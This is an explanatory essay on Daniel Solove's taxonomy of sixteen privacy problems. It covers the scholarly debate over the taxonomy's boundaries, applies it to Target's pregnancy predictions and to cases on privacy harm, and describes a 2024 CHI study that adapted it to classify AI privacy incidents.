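# Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy and its use in classifying AI privacy risks

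## Why Solove classified privacy problems instead of defining privacy

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, published his taxonomy of privacy as an article in 2006 and revised it in a 2008 book. It is probably the best-known classification of privacy problems in American law, and sorts sixteen types of problem into four groups: information collection, information processing, information dissemination and invasion. Solove deliberately left out a definition of privacy because he had concluded that a century of attempts to define it had used the wrong method, and that another attempt of the same kind would also fail.

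American lawyers usually trace privacy law to "The Right to Privacy", an 1890 article by two law partners, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. They thought new inventions were exposing people to a kind of distress for which the law gave no remedy, and they described privacy as the "right to be let alone". They took the phrase from a treatise on torts, the civil wrongs for which one person can sue another, by the judge Thomas Cooley, who had used it to explain why an attempted blow is a wrong. Solove (2002), in *Conceptualizing Privacy*, credited the article with founding the field but thought the phrase far too broad, since it doesn't specify the matters in which people should be let alone. He cited the legal scholar Anita Allen, who pointed out that on this definition a punch in the nose invades privacy as much as spying into a bedroom.

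In 1960 the torts scholar William Prosser read more than three hundred cases that had followed from the article. He found four wrongs in them: intrusion on seclusion, public disclosure of private facts, publicity that puts someone in a false light, and appropriation of someone's name or likeness. Prosser thought the four had "almost nothing in common" apart from the name and a loose link to being let alone, so he had already given up on a single definition. Solove thought four categories were too few because Prosser had covered only what judges had decided in tort suits by 1960. Congress has since passed several dozen privacy statutes, on subjects ranging from student records to video rentals, and the courts have also developed constitutional protections. Solove also wanted a framework for future law, and a list of past decisions could not provide one.

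### The trouble with single definitions

Solove sorted the existing theories of privacy under six headings: the right to be let alone, limited access to the self, secrecy, control over personal information, personhood, and intimacy. He argued that nearly all the theorists had looked for a set of features that every case of privacy has and nothing else has, then checked the result against how people use the word "privacy." A definition fails this check if it excludes medical records or counts a punch in the nose as a privacy violation.

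Defining privacy as secrecy is too narrow, because people routinely share information with some people and keep it from others. An employee who complains about the boss to a colleague has not agreed that the boss should hear it. Judge Richard Posner, the best-known defender of the secrecy definition, treated privacy as a power to conceal facts about oneself. On this view, a fact stops being private once it gets out. The US Supreme Court has often reasoned this way about the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), it held that people can expect no privacy in rubbish bags they leave at the kerb, since animals, children and scavengers can get at them.

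The theory of privacy as control over information handles the employee's case better. On this view, which the political scientist Alan Westin made famous in 1967, privacy is people's claim to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. But the theory deals only with information. Angel and Calo, later critics of Solove, agree in *Distinguishing Privacy Law* that theories of control leave out the freedom to make intimate decisions, such as whether to use contraception, and the freedom from unwanted physical intrusion. Taken literally, the theory also covers too much. The fact that a neighbour owns a red car is information about her, but nobody invades her privacy by mentioning it. Solove (2026) added a practical complaint in *Against Privacy Essentialism*. He cited interviews in which the legal scholar Ari Waldman found engineers at technology companies reducing privacy to notices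 and consent boxes, or to encryption, and so missing what was worrying about tracking people's data.

Attempts to fix a definition of privacy that is too vague tend to make it too narrow, and vice versa. The legal theorist Ruth Gavison saw that "limited access to the self" was vague, so in 1980 she divided access into secrecy, anonymity and solitude. Solove thought hers was the most compelling version of the idea. Her definition was more precise, but it excluded harassment and government interference in decisions about one's body and family, as Gavison acknowledged.

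Solove found another approach in the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Wittgenstein observed that no single feature is common to all games. Board games share many features with card games, but ball games lack some of these and have others of their own. He compared this pattern to the likeness between relatives, who may share a build, a gait or an eye colour without all sharing any one trait. In Solove's pluralistic conception of privacy, the word "privacy" likewise names many related problems that need not all have a feature in common.

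Wittgenstein's example of games shows that a concept can lack a common feature, but it doesn't establish that privacy is such a concept. In 2002, Solove acknowledged that Wittgenstein's argument did not mean that every search for a common denominator would fail. The evidence that privacy has no common feature is the long record of failed definitions, and someone could still find one that works. By 2026, Solove had taken a firmer position, arguing that any feature broad enough to cover everything people mean by privacy would also cover nearly everything else.

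### Starting from problems

Without a common feature to define privacy by, Solove needed another starting point. He drew on pragmatism, the American philosophical tradition that judges ideas by their consequences, and in particular on John Dewey's view that inquiry should start from difficulties people actually meet. *Understanding Privacy*, the 2008 book that sets out Solove's full theory, therefore takes the privacy problem as its unit of analysis. A privacy problem is an activity that disrupts something people value. It differs from a privacy harm, which is the injury a person then suffers, such as lost money or distress.

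Surveillance shows how the method works. A court that equates privacy with private places will say that a camera in a public square does not invade privacy. Solove asks what the watching disrupts. Even in a public square, people who know that someone is watching may read, speak and associate less freely, and the watchers may gain power that they can abuse. Solove accepts that the camera's benefits may outweigh this damage, but concludes that nobody can weigh the two without first describing the damage.

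Solove applies the same reasoning to the value of privacy, which he argues is not uniform. Protection against a privacy problem is as valuable as the activities the problem disrupts, and he judges the value of those activities by their importance to society rather than as a matter of individual rights. Protecting dissidents' reading habits may therefore matter a great deal, while protecting some other kind of information matters very little.

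Solove included problems that had achieved "a significant degree of social recognition", meaning that they were already treated as privacy problems in law, history, scholarship or culture. He relied most on law, because a statute or a judgment is concrete evidence that a society thought a problem worth acting on. He drew on legal and academic writing and did not survey the public. Including a problem does not mean that it should have a legal remedy, since there may be good reasons for the law not to intervene.

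The list of privacy problems must change as recognition of them changes. Solove called his theory "a snapshot of one point in an ongoing evolutionary process", and he later applied the phrase to the taxonomy. He had first meant to call the 2006 article "A Cartography of Privacy", and he still thinks map-making is the better comparison. Others have revised parts of the taxonomy. In 2024, for example, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues added a category for AI systems that infer character from physical appearance.

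### The boundary objection

Without a definition, it is hard to see what could keep anything off the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this objection in his 2011 article *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*. He argued that a definition supplies a limiting principle, which lets someone deny that a given harm has to do with privacy, and a rule of recognition, which lets someone identify a new privacy harm when it first appears. Social recognition supplies neither, so a person has no basis for arguing that courts and scholars have wrongly accepted some harm as a privacy harm, or for identifying a new one before they recognize it.

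Calo returned to the subject in 2024 with María Angel, a doctoral candidate in law at the same university. They argue that the test comes down to whether "the right people" talk about a harm as involving privacy. Their first example is discrimination that works through data, as when a company charges families in a mostly Asian American neighbourhood more for test preparation. Their second is algorithmic manipulation, which uses personal data and behavioural science to bypass people's deliberation and steer their choices. Neither was on Solove's 2006 list, although Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had described bias in computer systems in 1996, and the legal scholar Arthur Miller had warned in the early 1970s that predicting people's behaviour by computer could lead to attempts to manipulate them. In 2022 Solove and Danielle Citron, another privacy scholar, included both in a typology of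 privacy harms. The typology did not include other problems that depend on personal data, such as unfair automated decisions about welfare or news feeds that narrow what people see. Angel and Calo can find no principle that explains which harms were included.

Their example is slightly imprecise, because the 2006 list sorts activities and the 2022 typology sorts injuries. Discrimination can be an injury that results from combining or reusing people's data without being a seventeenth type of problem. But this distinction doesn't solve the test's problem, because it is just as hard to explain why a list of privacy injuries should include discrimination but not unfair procedure.

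Angel and Calo also think that applying the privacy label so widely does harm. Discrimination is wrong because it is unfair, and a sceptical court that hears it described as a privacy matter may take it less seriously or miss the point of the complaint. Their most concrete example is abortion. The Supreme Court had based the right to abortion on privacy, and when it withdrew that right in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the majority remarked that the Constitution does not mention privacy. Angel and Calo suggest that arguments from liberty or equality might have given the right a stronger basis.

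Privacy problems in the taxonomy can also conflict with each other, which the legal scholar David Pozen has named "privacy-privacy tradeoffs". For example, to check an AI system for bias, its developers may have to let outsiders examine training data that contain personal information. If bias and access are both privacy problems, then both sides of the dispute can appeal to privacy, and the taxonomy has no ranking to settle it. Angel and Calo claim that the shared label also makes such conflicts harder to see.

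### Solove's reply

Solove's main answer is that narrow conceptions of privacy have left people unprotected. Besides the rubbish bags, he lists Supreme Court decisions that found no reasonable expectation of privacy in bank records or in the phone numbers a person dials. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged people as potential terrorists, and the Court refused to hear claims from those whose files the agency had not sent to anyone. Solove thinks the judges recognized harm only in disclosure. He contrasts these cases with *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court held that people keep an expectation of privacy in phone location records, even though the records trace movements in public. He also faults California's consumer privacy statute for focusing on the sale and sharing of data while neglecting much of the harm from collecting and using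 it.

The losses are real, but a definition of privacy may not have caused them. *TransUnion* was about who may sue in a federal court, and judges who want to limit lawsuits can do so under any theory of privacy. Solove writes only that the Court "apparently" saw no privacy harm. Still, he has a list of cases, and he challenges his critics to produce even one in which a broad conception of privacy reduced protection, which he says they have not done.

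Solove's reply does not discuss *Dobbs*, which they had offered as a counterexample. The example is open to dispute. The majority also held that the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of liberty does not extend to abortion, so an argument from liberty would probably have fared no better before the same judges. The privacy reasoning at issue also dates from the 1960s and 1970s, long before Solove's list. But opponents of a right did use the vagueness of the word "privacy" in this case, and Solove needed to address it to support his claim that there are no such cases.

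Solove is more persuasive on dilution. In his usage, a privacy problem can also be a problem of another kind. Algorithmic discrimination, for example, can be partly about unfairness and partly about what a company did with someone's data, and a lawyer can argue both. Fairness is already part of the field, since much of modern privacy law builds on a set of rules called the Fair Information Practice Principles. A sharp boundary would force a decision on whether such mixed cases count as privacy problems, and Solove fears that no other body of law would cover the ones left out. He points out that legislatures have begun to address manipulation in privacy statutes, through rules against "dark patterns", interfaces that undermine a user's choices. He concedes that nobody can know whether legislatures would otherwise have passed separate laws.

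Solove concedes that the taxonomy is not designed to settle conflicts between values, which call for "a larger theory of the good". He denies that this is a special defect. One person's free speech can silence another's, and nobody proposes to break up the concept of free speech for that reason. If bias were not classified as a privacy problem, developers would still face the same choice about their training data. The taxonomy therefore does not create these conflicts, though it gives no help to anyone who has to decide between two privacy problems.

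Angel and Calo would replace social recognition with a requirement that a privacy problem involve an observation that exposes people to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless. Solove replies that almost every relationship is unbalanced to some degree, so the test depends almost entirely on the meaning of "observation", which they never define. If it means watching or gathering data, the test excludes disclosure. A man who posts his former wife's secrets online has observed nothing new, and the two may have known equally much about each other. The test would also exclude deepfakes, which show people doing things they never did. If observation means doing anything with information, the test covers almost everything, including the discrimination and manipulation that Angel and Calo had used to show that social recognition was too loose. Solove adds that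 they cite only a handful of established privacy scholars as authority for the test, which is what they had criticized him for doing.

Another suggested approach defines privacy by the values it serves, such as autonomy, trust or democracy. Solove objects that many other things also serve democracy, so knowing what privacy serves does not help distinguish it from them.

These criticisms seriously weaken the three-part test. They do less to weaken the objection behind it, which does not depend on the critics having a good test of their own. The label "essentialist" also does not fit Angel and Calo very well. They say more than once that they are not asking for a single definition. They mainly want scholars to state openly why a given problem belongs to privacy, and Solove wants something similar. He argues that no higher authority exists, so anyone may propose adding or removing a problem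 by pointing to resemblances, much as a common-law judge compares a new case with old ones, and by showing that the comparison is useful. This answers Calo's 2011 complaint about having to wait for official approval.

Solove does not give his critics the limit they asked for. He asks them to name one entry that should come off the list, and they name none, but they had objected that he has no criterion for what belongs, and a list can lack a criterion even when every entry is sound. Any two things resemble each other in some respect, and he does not say how much resemblance is enough, or how much recognition counts as significant. Two scholars could agree on every likeness between a narrowing news feed and surveillance and still disagree about whether the news feed belongs on the list, and the method would not settle their disagreement. Solove accepts that there are no definitive answers,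 and he describes his list as limited by what he had read. He writes that if he were drawing it up today, he would keep most of the original problems, perhaps split some, and probably add others.

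## The sixteen privacy problems and how they differ

Solove arranged his list along the path that information takes away from a person, which he described in *The Meaning and Value of Privacy* (2010), a short account of his book. The path starts with the "data subject", the person whose life is affected. Other people, companies and government bodies collect information about her. They then store, combine, search and use it, which he calls processing, and they may pass it on or publish it, which he calls dissemination. At each step the information moves further from her control. Invasion instead moves towards the person and need not involve information, as when someone hammers on a stranger's door at midnight.

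The first three groups roughly match what privacy specialists call the information life cycle, which runs from the creation of data to its deletion. Solove uses the cycle to argue against accounts of privacy that cover only collection or only dissemination, since problems arise at every stage. The match is imperfect because the list has no entry for keeping data too long.

The definitions in the table follow the 2010 essay. Most of the examples come from Enterprivacy Consulting Group's chart *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, and the example of disclosure comes from Solove's 2006 article of the same name, on which the chart is based. Lee and colleagues later reworded several of the definitions for AI systems.

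| Group | Problem | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording what a person does | A website tracks a visitor's cursor movements |
| Collection | Interrogation | Questioning or probing someone for information | An interviewer asks a job applicant whether she is married |
| Processing | Aggregation | Combining separate pieces of data about a person | A credit bureau merges a borrower's payment history from several lenders |
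| Processing | Identification | Linking information to a particular person | A researcher matches medical files to a state governor by date of birth, postcode and gender |
| Processing | Insecurity | Failing to guard stored information against leaks and improper access | A shop's website shows a customer's purchases to anyone who changes a number in the address bar |
| Processing | Secondary use | Using information for a new purpose without the person's consent | US officials use census data to find and intern people of Japanese descent in the Second World War |
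| Processing | Exclusion | Keeping people from knowing what data others hold about them, or from having a say in its use | A company secretly uses callers' histories to reorder its telephone queue |
| Dissemination | Breach of confidentiality | Breaking a promise to keep someone's information confidential | A doctor tells friends about a patient on social media |
| Dissemination | Disclosure | Revealing true information that changes how others judge a person | A newspaper reports the name of a rape victim |
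| Dissemination | Exposure | Revealing someone's nudity, grief or bodily functions | A shop makes a customer undress and so reveals her colostomy bag |
| Dissemination | Increased accessibility | Making available information easier to reach | A court puts its records online in searchable form with personal details left in |
| Dissemination | Blackmail | Threatening to disclose personal information | A dating site for adulterers charges customers to delete their accounts |
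| Dissemination | Appropriation | Using someone's identity to serve another's aims | A social media company puts users' pictures in advertisements |
| Dissemination | Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about someone | A lender reports a paid bill as unpaid |
| Invasion | Intrusion | Disturbing someone's tranquillity or solitude | An augmented reality game sends players onto private land |
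| Invasion | Decisional interference | Interfering in someone's decisions about her private affairs | A payment company refuses transactions for contraceptives |

### Problems that look alike

The sixteen types are defined by different criteria, so one act can fall under several of them. Breach of confidentiality depends on a relationship, exposure on the kind of information revealed, and insecurity on what might happen later.

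A doctor who tells a friend that a patient drinks too much breaches confidentiality. She has betrayed the patient by breaking a promise, even if the friend thinks no worse of him. If the friend does think worse of him, it is also a disclosure. A neighbour who saw the bottles and told the whole street would disclose the same fact without breaching any confidence. Exposure concerns things that reveal little about character, such as a photograph of the patient undressed for surgery. *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a digest of the 2006 article by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, quotes Solove's explanation that society teaches people to conceal nudity, injury, grief and excretion. Revealing these things humiliates people even though nobody blames them for it.

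Different law applies under each label. The American tort of public disclosure requires "publicity", while defamation requires "publication". *Restatement (Second) § 652D*, part of an influential summary of tort law, distinguishes the two. A defamatory remark to one other person is publication, but publicity means telling the public at large, or enough people that the fact is sure to spread. The patient would therefore probably lose a disclosure claim over the remark to one friend, but he could still sue the doctor for breaching a confidence.

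Ann Bartow, then a law professor at the University of South Carolina, was not convinced by these distinctions. In *A Feeling of Unease About Privacy Law* (2006), she pointed out that people do judge the character of someone who fails to close the curtains, so exposure overlaps with disclosure. She also expected cautious lawyers to plead every problem in the taxonomy. The types do overlap, but that would be a serious fault only if each act had to fit only one type. The doctor's case shows that two labels for the same act can still have different legal results.

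Surveillance and aggregation are also easy to confuse, because both can leave someone knowing a great deal about a person. Surveillance gathers information, while aggregation combines facts that were harmless separately to learn something new, and it can begin after the gathering has stopped. A rule against surveillance therefore doesn't stop a company from combining records it already holds lawfully. Aggregation also doesn't require identifying anyone, since a database can hold detailed profiles with little connection to known individuals. Identification can likewise happen without aggregation, as when guards at a checkpoint identify everyone who passes but know almost nothing else about them.

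The US Supreme Court recognized aggregation in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Act exempts some records whose release would invade privacy. Much of the information in a criminal record, such as arrests, charges and convictions, is already in public files around the country, but the Court let the FBI withhold the record. It saw a "vast difference" between papers that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations and a "computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

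Solove treats the decision as a rare exception to the American courts' habit of equating privacy with secrecy. It was also narrow, since the Court was interpreting an exemption in a records statute, and Medico gained no right to stop a private investigator from visiting the same courthouses. The Court first applied similar reasoning to police searches in *Carpenter* in 2018, observing that a long record of a person's movements also reveals their political, religious and sexual associations.

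*Reporters Committee* also helps explain why increased accessibility is on the list. Compiling Medico's record was aggregation, and handing it to anyone who asked would have made the facts in it more accessible. The Court used "practical obscurity" to mean the protection a fact has when it is hard to find. Few people will visit three county courthouses to check up on a neighbour, but many would type his name into a search box. Increased accessibility lets more people find facts that were already available, including people with only idle reasons for looking.

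Anderson takes the opposing view in *The Mythical Right to Obscurity*, defending the traditional rule that nothing already public can be private. The paper opens with the good example of citizens who were arrested after they filmed police misconduct and put the videos online. A right to obscurity could protect those officers from scrutiny. Bartow raised the related difficulty that Solove rejects a simple division between public and private information but offers no scale of how accessible each kind of record should be. Without one, a judge can accept that searchable court files cause a problem and still not know which files to take down.

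Insecurity is carelessness that leaves people open to a leak, whether or not one happens. Solove defined decisional interference in 2006 as interference by the government, but the 2010 definition is wider and does not say who must be interfering. Bartow complained that she could not easily find the right to use contraceptives, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), anywhere in the taxonomy. It belongs under decisional interference, although it is easy to overlook in a list centred on information.

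### Target's pregnancy predictions

In February 2012, Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times Magazine* that the retailer Target had learned to predict which customers were pregnant. New parents change their shopping habits, and Target wanted to reach them months before a birth appeared in public records and competitors began sending offers. Duhigg also described a man near Minneapolis who complained that Target was sending baby coupons to his daughter, a high-school student. The man later apologized because she was pregnant. Target said that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccurate information, and the anecdote does not show that the prediction, rather than an ordinary mailing, produced the coupons. As Duhigg told it, however, the story involves several of Solove's problems at once.

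Target gave shoppers an identification number where it could and attached their purchases, coupons and website visits to it. Recording what people do over months is surveillance in Solove's broad sense, which includes data gathering, and the matching remedy is notice or limits at the moment of collection. Taken alone, this is a weak case of surveillance, since shops normally keep receipts. Linking the number to a name or a payment card is identification, and the natural remedy is to let people shop anonymously. Interrogation does not fit well because, in Solove's sense, it involves at least some pressure to answer, and women who joined Target's baby registry volunteered their due dates.

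Target's statisticians then studied what women on the registry had bought. They found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that together let them score other shoppers for pregnancy and estimate a due date. Target could also buy outside data, such as income and marital status. This is aggregation, and it is the central problem in the case because no single purchase revealed a pregnancy. Solove's taxonomy has no separate category for inference, so aggregation has to cover both combining the data and making predictions from them. A remedy would limit which data a company may combine or what it may derive from them, and American law had few such limits for retailers.

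This is also secondary use, because people provided these data to pay for goods or set up a gift list. A remedy for secondary use is to require companies to get consent before using data for a new purpose. The case also involves exclusion, because the shoppers did not know the score existed and could not correct it. The usual remedy for exclusion is a right to see and dispute one's file, such as Americans have for their credit reports.

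If the father learned of his daughter's pregnancy from the coupons, Target had revealed a true and sensitive fact to someone whose judgement mattered to her, which the taxonomy calls disclosure. The disclosure tort would probably not help her, because telling one parent does not make a fact public. It is also unclear whether Target broke a promise, so a claim for breach of confidentiality would depend on its privacy policy. If the prediction had been wrong, the coupons might have amounted to distortion. Unwanted post is at most a slight intrusion.

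Several labels do not apply. Her pregnancy was not already public, so Target did not increase its accessibility. The company also did not threaten her (blackmail) or reveal her body (exposure). Insecurity does not apply either, though it does apply to a later, unrelated incident in which hackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from Target in late 2013.

Decisional interference is the hardest to judge. Target did not interfere with anyone's decision to have a child, but it wanted to change what people bought while their habits were unsettled. According to Duhigg, it began placing baby coupons beside offers for lawnmowers so that women would not realize what it knew. This looks more like manipulation, which is not one of the sixteen types.

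### Problems and harms

The taxonomy can name the problems in the Target story, but it does not establish how badly anyone was hurt. This was Bartow's main criticism of the taxonomy, which she said had "too much doctrine, and not enough dead bodies". She thought Solove kept relying on unease and self-censorship and rarely explained why a court should care. She suggested stronger examples: patients who avoid medical tests for fear the results will get out, people who lose jobs or housing over a diagnosis, and victims of identity theft. She also asked why the law should protect behaviour that people give up once they can be held accountable for it.

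Solove (2007) answered her in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, an essay on the popular defence of government surveillance that law-abiding people have nothing to hide. His example was the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' telephone records. He first put the defence in its strongest form: computers would sift the records, few officials would see them, most calls are not embarrassing, and preventing a terrorist attack is very valuable. He replied that the defence covers only surveillance and the revealing of secrets. The agency could combine dull facts into revealing ones (aggregation). It kept the programme secret and let nobody check the data (exclusion), and it said little about what else it might do with the data, which invites secondary use. An innocent person also has no easy way to rebut a prediction about something they have not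 yet done.

Solove thought that Bartow, like people who say they have nothing to hide, expected privacy harms to be visceral. Only in exceptional cases do privacy problems lead to deaths. A stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after obtaining her address from motor vehicle records, and another killed Amy Boyer with the help of information from a database company. Solove wrote that "privacy is not a horror movie" and compared most privacy problems to pollution, in which many small acts by different people add up to serious damage. The harm may also be structural, as when an agency gains power over citizens who cannot question it.

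The pollution comparison explains how a problem can be serious without a dramatic victim. It does not provide the evidence Bartow wanted, and Solove admitted that it is often very hard to show that surveillance has deterred anyone from speaking. Her complaint also mattered in practice. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to the government despite its privacy policy. Solove classed this as a breach of confidentiality, but a federal court rejected the passengers' contract claim, partly because they had not alleged any damages from the breach.

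*Privacy Harms*, a 2022 article by Citron and Solove, tried to fill this gap with a typology of seven main types of harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. Autonomy harms include manipulation, loss of control over one's data and chilling effects, which deter people from lawful activity. Relationship harms include the loss of trust when someone betrays a confidence. Any one problem can lead to several of these harms. Insecurity may cause financial loss for one customer and only worry for another, and the disclosure of an address may lead to an assault. In the Target story, the clearest candidates are manipulation of the shoppers and damage to the relationship between the daughter and her father.

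The article's purpose was largely legal. To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury, and in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) the Supreme Court held that a company's violation of a statute does not always count as one. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made the requirement stricter. A car dealer had refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report included a warning that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to take reasonable care that their reports are accurate. The Court allowed that claim for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses and refused it for the other 6,332. The majority compared a false warning in an internal file to a defamatory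 letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

The taxonomy separates the two groups as well. Distortion means spreading false information, so only people whose reports TransUnion sent to others suffered it. The remaining 6,332 faced other problems, including exclusion, because TransUnion left the warning out of the file copies it sent to consumers who asked for them. Solove recalls that he and Citron criticized the Court for overlooking that people can lose loans or jobs because of errors in their files, and that anyone would be distressed to be labelled a potential terrorist. The argument from distress is weaker than it looks, because the majority found no evidence that the 6,332 knew about the warnings. The argument from lost loans is about a risk, and the Court held that a risk that never comes about does not by itself support a claim for damages.

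Citron and Solove therefore also argued that courts should not always require proof of harm. They wrote that the requirement makes sense when a lawsuit is meant to compensate someone, but much less sense when a statute uses private lawsuits to deter companies. Their proposal would have helped the 6,332 people more than any list of harms, but the Court would have to change its position to adopt it. Under the current test, an intangible injury must closely resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognized. The majority's examples were damage to reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion, so lawyers have little to cite when the injury is loss of control over data.

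An older tort, appropriation, might offer a way around the test. Courts have recognized it for more than a century, mostly when businesses used someone's name or face. In *Data as Likeness*, Takhshid (2024) proposes treating personal data as part of a person's likeness, so that collecting or using the data without permission would be appropriation. A Target customer who sued on this theory would have to persuade a judge that her purchases of lotion and vitamins were part of her likeness.

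## How the CHI 2024 study turned the taxonomy into a measure of what AI changes

Solove published his list in 2006, before most people had used face recognition or an image generator, and he tied none of its entries to a particular technology. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore used it as a baseline in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!*, which they presented at CHI, a large academic conference on how people use computers. The five researchers, four from Carnegie Mellon University and one from Oxford, wanted to compare recent incidents with privacy problems from before modern AI to see what AI had changed. They did not want to redefine privacy.

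The researchers judged how AI affected each privacy problem in an incident, which they call a "risk". AI created the risk if the technology's capabilities or requirements were "fundamental enablers" of it, as with deepfake pornography. AI exacerbated the risk if those capabilities or requirements were not the root cause but increased the risk's scale, scope, frequency or intensity. Otherwise, AI left the risk unchanged. A risk can count as created even if it falls under one of Solove's existing categories. For example, faking a nude photograph is a new way of causing exposure, which was already on his list.

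Solove's 2006 taxonomy, which the study uses as its baseline, lists categories but does not record quantities, such as how much surveillance there was at the time. Classifying a risk as "exacerbated" therefore depends on the researchers' judgement of what an incident would have looked like without AI.

### Choosing and coding the incidents

The incidents came from the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC), a public database that accepts submissions from anyone and that journalism professionals curate. On 16 August 2023 it held 1,049 cases, of which 364, from 2012 to 2023, had a privacy tag. Two coders reviewed the material linked to each of the 364. They kept a case if the technology supposedly involved AI or another algorithmic method, real people were using it, and it put their privacy at risk. They dropped 21 cases that did not involve AI and 33 that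 did not involve privacy, such as complaints about bias or copyright, which left 310. To check the tags, they also read a random sample of 69 of the 685 cases without a privacy tag. Eleven involved a privacy risk, which brought the total to 321.

The first author built the codebook on 132 cases, in discussion with the other four. A second coder then worked through the same cases, and the two settled every disagreement. Next, both coded another 65 cases independently. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa that averaged 0.94 across the categories and was lowest for secondary use, at 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. One coder did the remaining 124 cases alone.

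Some of these scores rest on very few cases. Only 17 of the 321 incidents involved exposure, so a batch of 65 would contain three or four on average, and the perfect kappa for exposure reflects agreement on roughly that many. A more serious limitation is that kappa measures only agreement on whether a category applied to an incident. The coders reached the three verdicts by discussing each incident together, so it is unknown whether two people working separately would have agreed on them. The verdicts are also harder to judge, because they require imagining the same product without AI.

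### From sixteen categories to twelve

The coders found no incidents of interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality or decisional interference. They merged appropriation into distortion because the two always appeared together. For example, someone who fakes a celebrity's voice to make racist remarks both uses her identity and spreads a falsehood about her. That left eleven categories, and adding physiognomy made twelve. Lee and colleagues expect that incidents in the four empty categories may still appear, and later researchers have looked for some.

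The researchers also reworded several of Solove's definitions to fit the incidents they were classifying, and this affected the counts. Solove's intrusion is broad enough to include an unwanted message, but the new definition covers only solitude "in physical space". Intrusion still became the largest category, with 160 incidents, because the coders applied it to monitoring. Their examples include cameras that track attendance at a university in Nanjing, webcams that watch employees at work, and Ring doorbells that record the neighbours. Solove's taxonomy would put most of this under surveillance. The paper does not give the number of incidents with both labels, but it attributes most of the intrusion to a "centralized surveillance infrastructure", so intrusion and surveillance, the study's two largest categories, probably overlap heavily and may consist mostly of the same incidents.

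The definition of interrogation became narrower too. It now requires covert data collection during questioning, so prying questions alone no longer count. The paper's example is a lie detector. Even so, the category may not be empty. Insurers and lenders used a system called DeepScore to judge from people's voices whether they were being deceptive. If those people were answering questions at the time, this was close to a lie detector test, but the coders classed it as physiognomy.

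The coders treated breach of confidentiality as a betrayal between two people, although Solove had applied it to an airline that broke its privacy policy. The dataset includes Flo, a period-tracking app whose makers promised to keep users' data private but allegedly told Facebook when users were menstruating and whether they intended to get pregnant. That is a breach of confidentiality by Solove's definition, but the coders classed it as exposure. Finding no incidents in a category is therefore weak evidence that AI has had no effect there.

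### Physiognomy

The new category covers 27 incidents in which AI inferred personality, social traits or emotions from a person's physical attributes. Physiognomy held that a person's face reveals their character, and phrenology held that the shape of their skull does. Both are discredited. Machine learning can revive them because a developer can train a model to correlate almost any input with any label, whether or not the two are really connected. The incidents include a classifier that guesses sexual orientation from photographs, research that tried to predict criminality from faces, and teaching software that estimates students' engagement from their expressions.

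Lee and colleagues separate physiognomy from aggregation because they think aggregation involves deductions from facts, whereas physiognomy involves unfounded claims about a person's inner life. Another reason is that people know something about the data used in aggregation, such as their purchases, and have some control over them, but they have no control over their physical features. Lee and colleagues add that careless use of models to make such claims could revive the pseudosciences, which would harm society as well as the people being judged.

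These reasons do not separate aggregation from physiognomy very well. The aggregation incidents include an Argentine government model that predicted teenage pregnancy from girls' names and addresses, and a service that used babysitters' social media posts to score their risk of drug abuse. "Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks" calls predictions of this kind "baseless", and a girl in a poor district has little control over her address. Some of the physiognomy incidents involve traits that a model may infer quite accurately, such as age. Others involve ethnicity, including research aimed at recognizing Uyghurs, where greater accuracy could make the harm worse. People judged character from faces long before computers existed, so by the paper's test AI may have exacerbated this risk without creating it.

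A better argument for the new category is that aggregation combines several pieces of data about a person, while a face classifier can work from one photograph. Solove's 2006 list has no good place for that. But it also has no good place for a model that infers an illness from a single typed message, which involves no physical attribute. The coders found a real gap in the list, but it probably concerns inference in general, not just physiognomy.

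### What the coders found

The coders could give an incident several labels, and they gave 820 in all, about two and a half per incident. The totals in this table and the split between verdicts were calculated from the paper's figures.

| Category | Incidents | Created | Exacerbated | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 160 | 0 | 154 | 6 |
| Surveillance | 150 | 0 | 134 | 16 |
| Exclusion | 149 | 0 | 73 | 76 |
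| Identification | 124 | 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggregation | 49 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 45 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Secondary use | 39 | 0 | 33 | 6 |
| Physiognomy | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Increased accessibility | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Distortion | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Insecurity | 17 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| All labels | 820 | 251 | 436 | 133 |

*Privacy in the Age of AI*, a short opinion piece by the research group in *Communications of the ACM*, summarizes the pattern: AI's capabilities create new kinds of intrusion, while its need for data makes familiar ones worse. In January 2023, for example, QTCinderella, a streamer on the video platform Twitch, pleaded with her followers to stop sharing links to a site that hosted deepfake pornography of her and other women. This was a new kind of intrusion because AI could generate an intimate picture of her without anyone having to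 obtain a real one.

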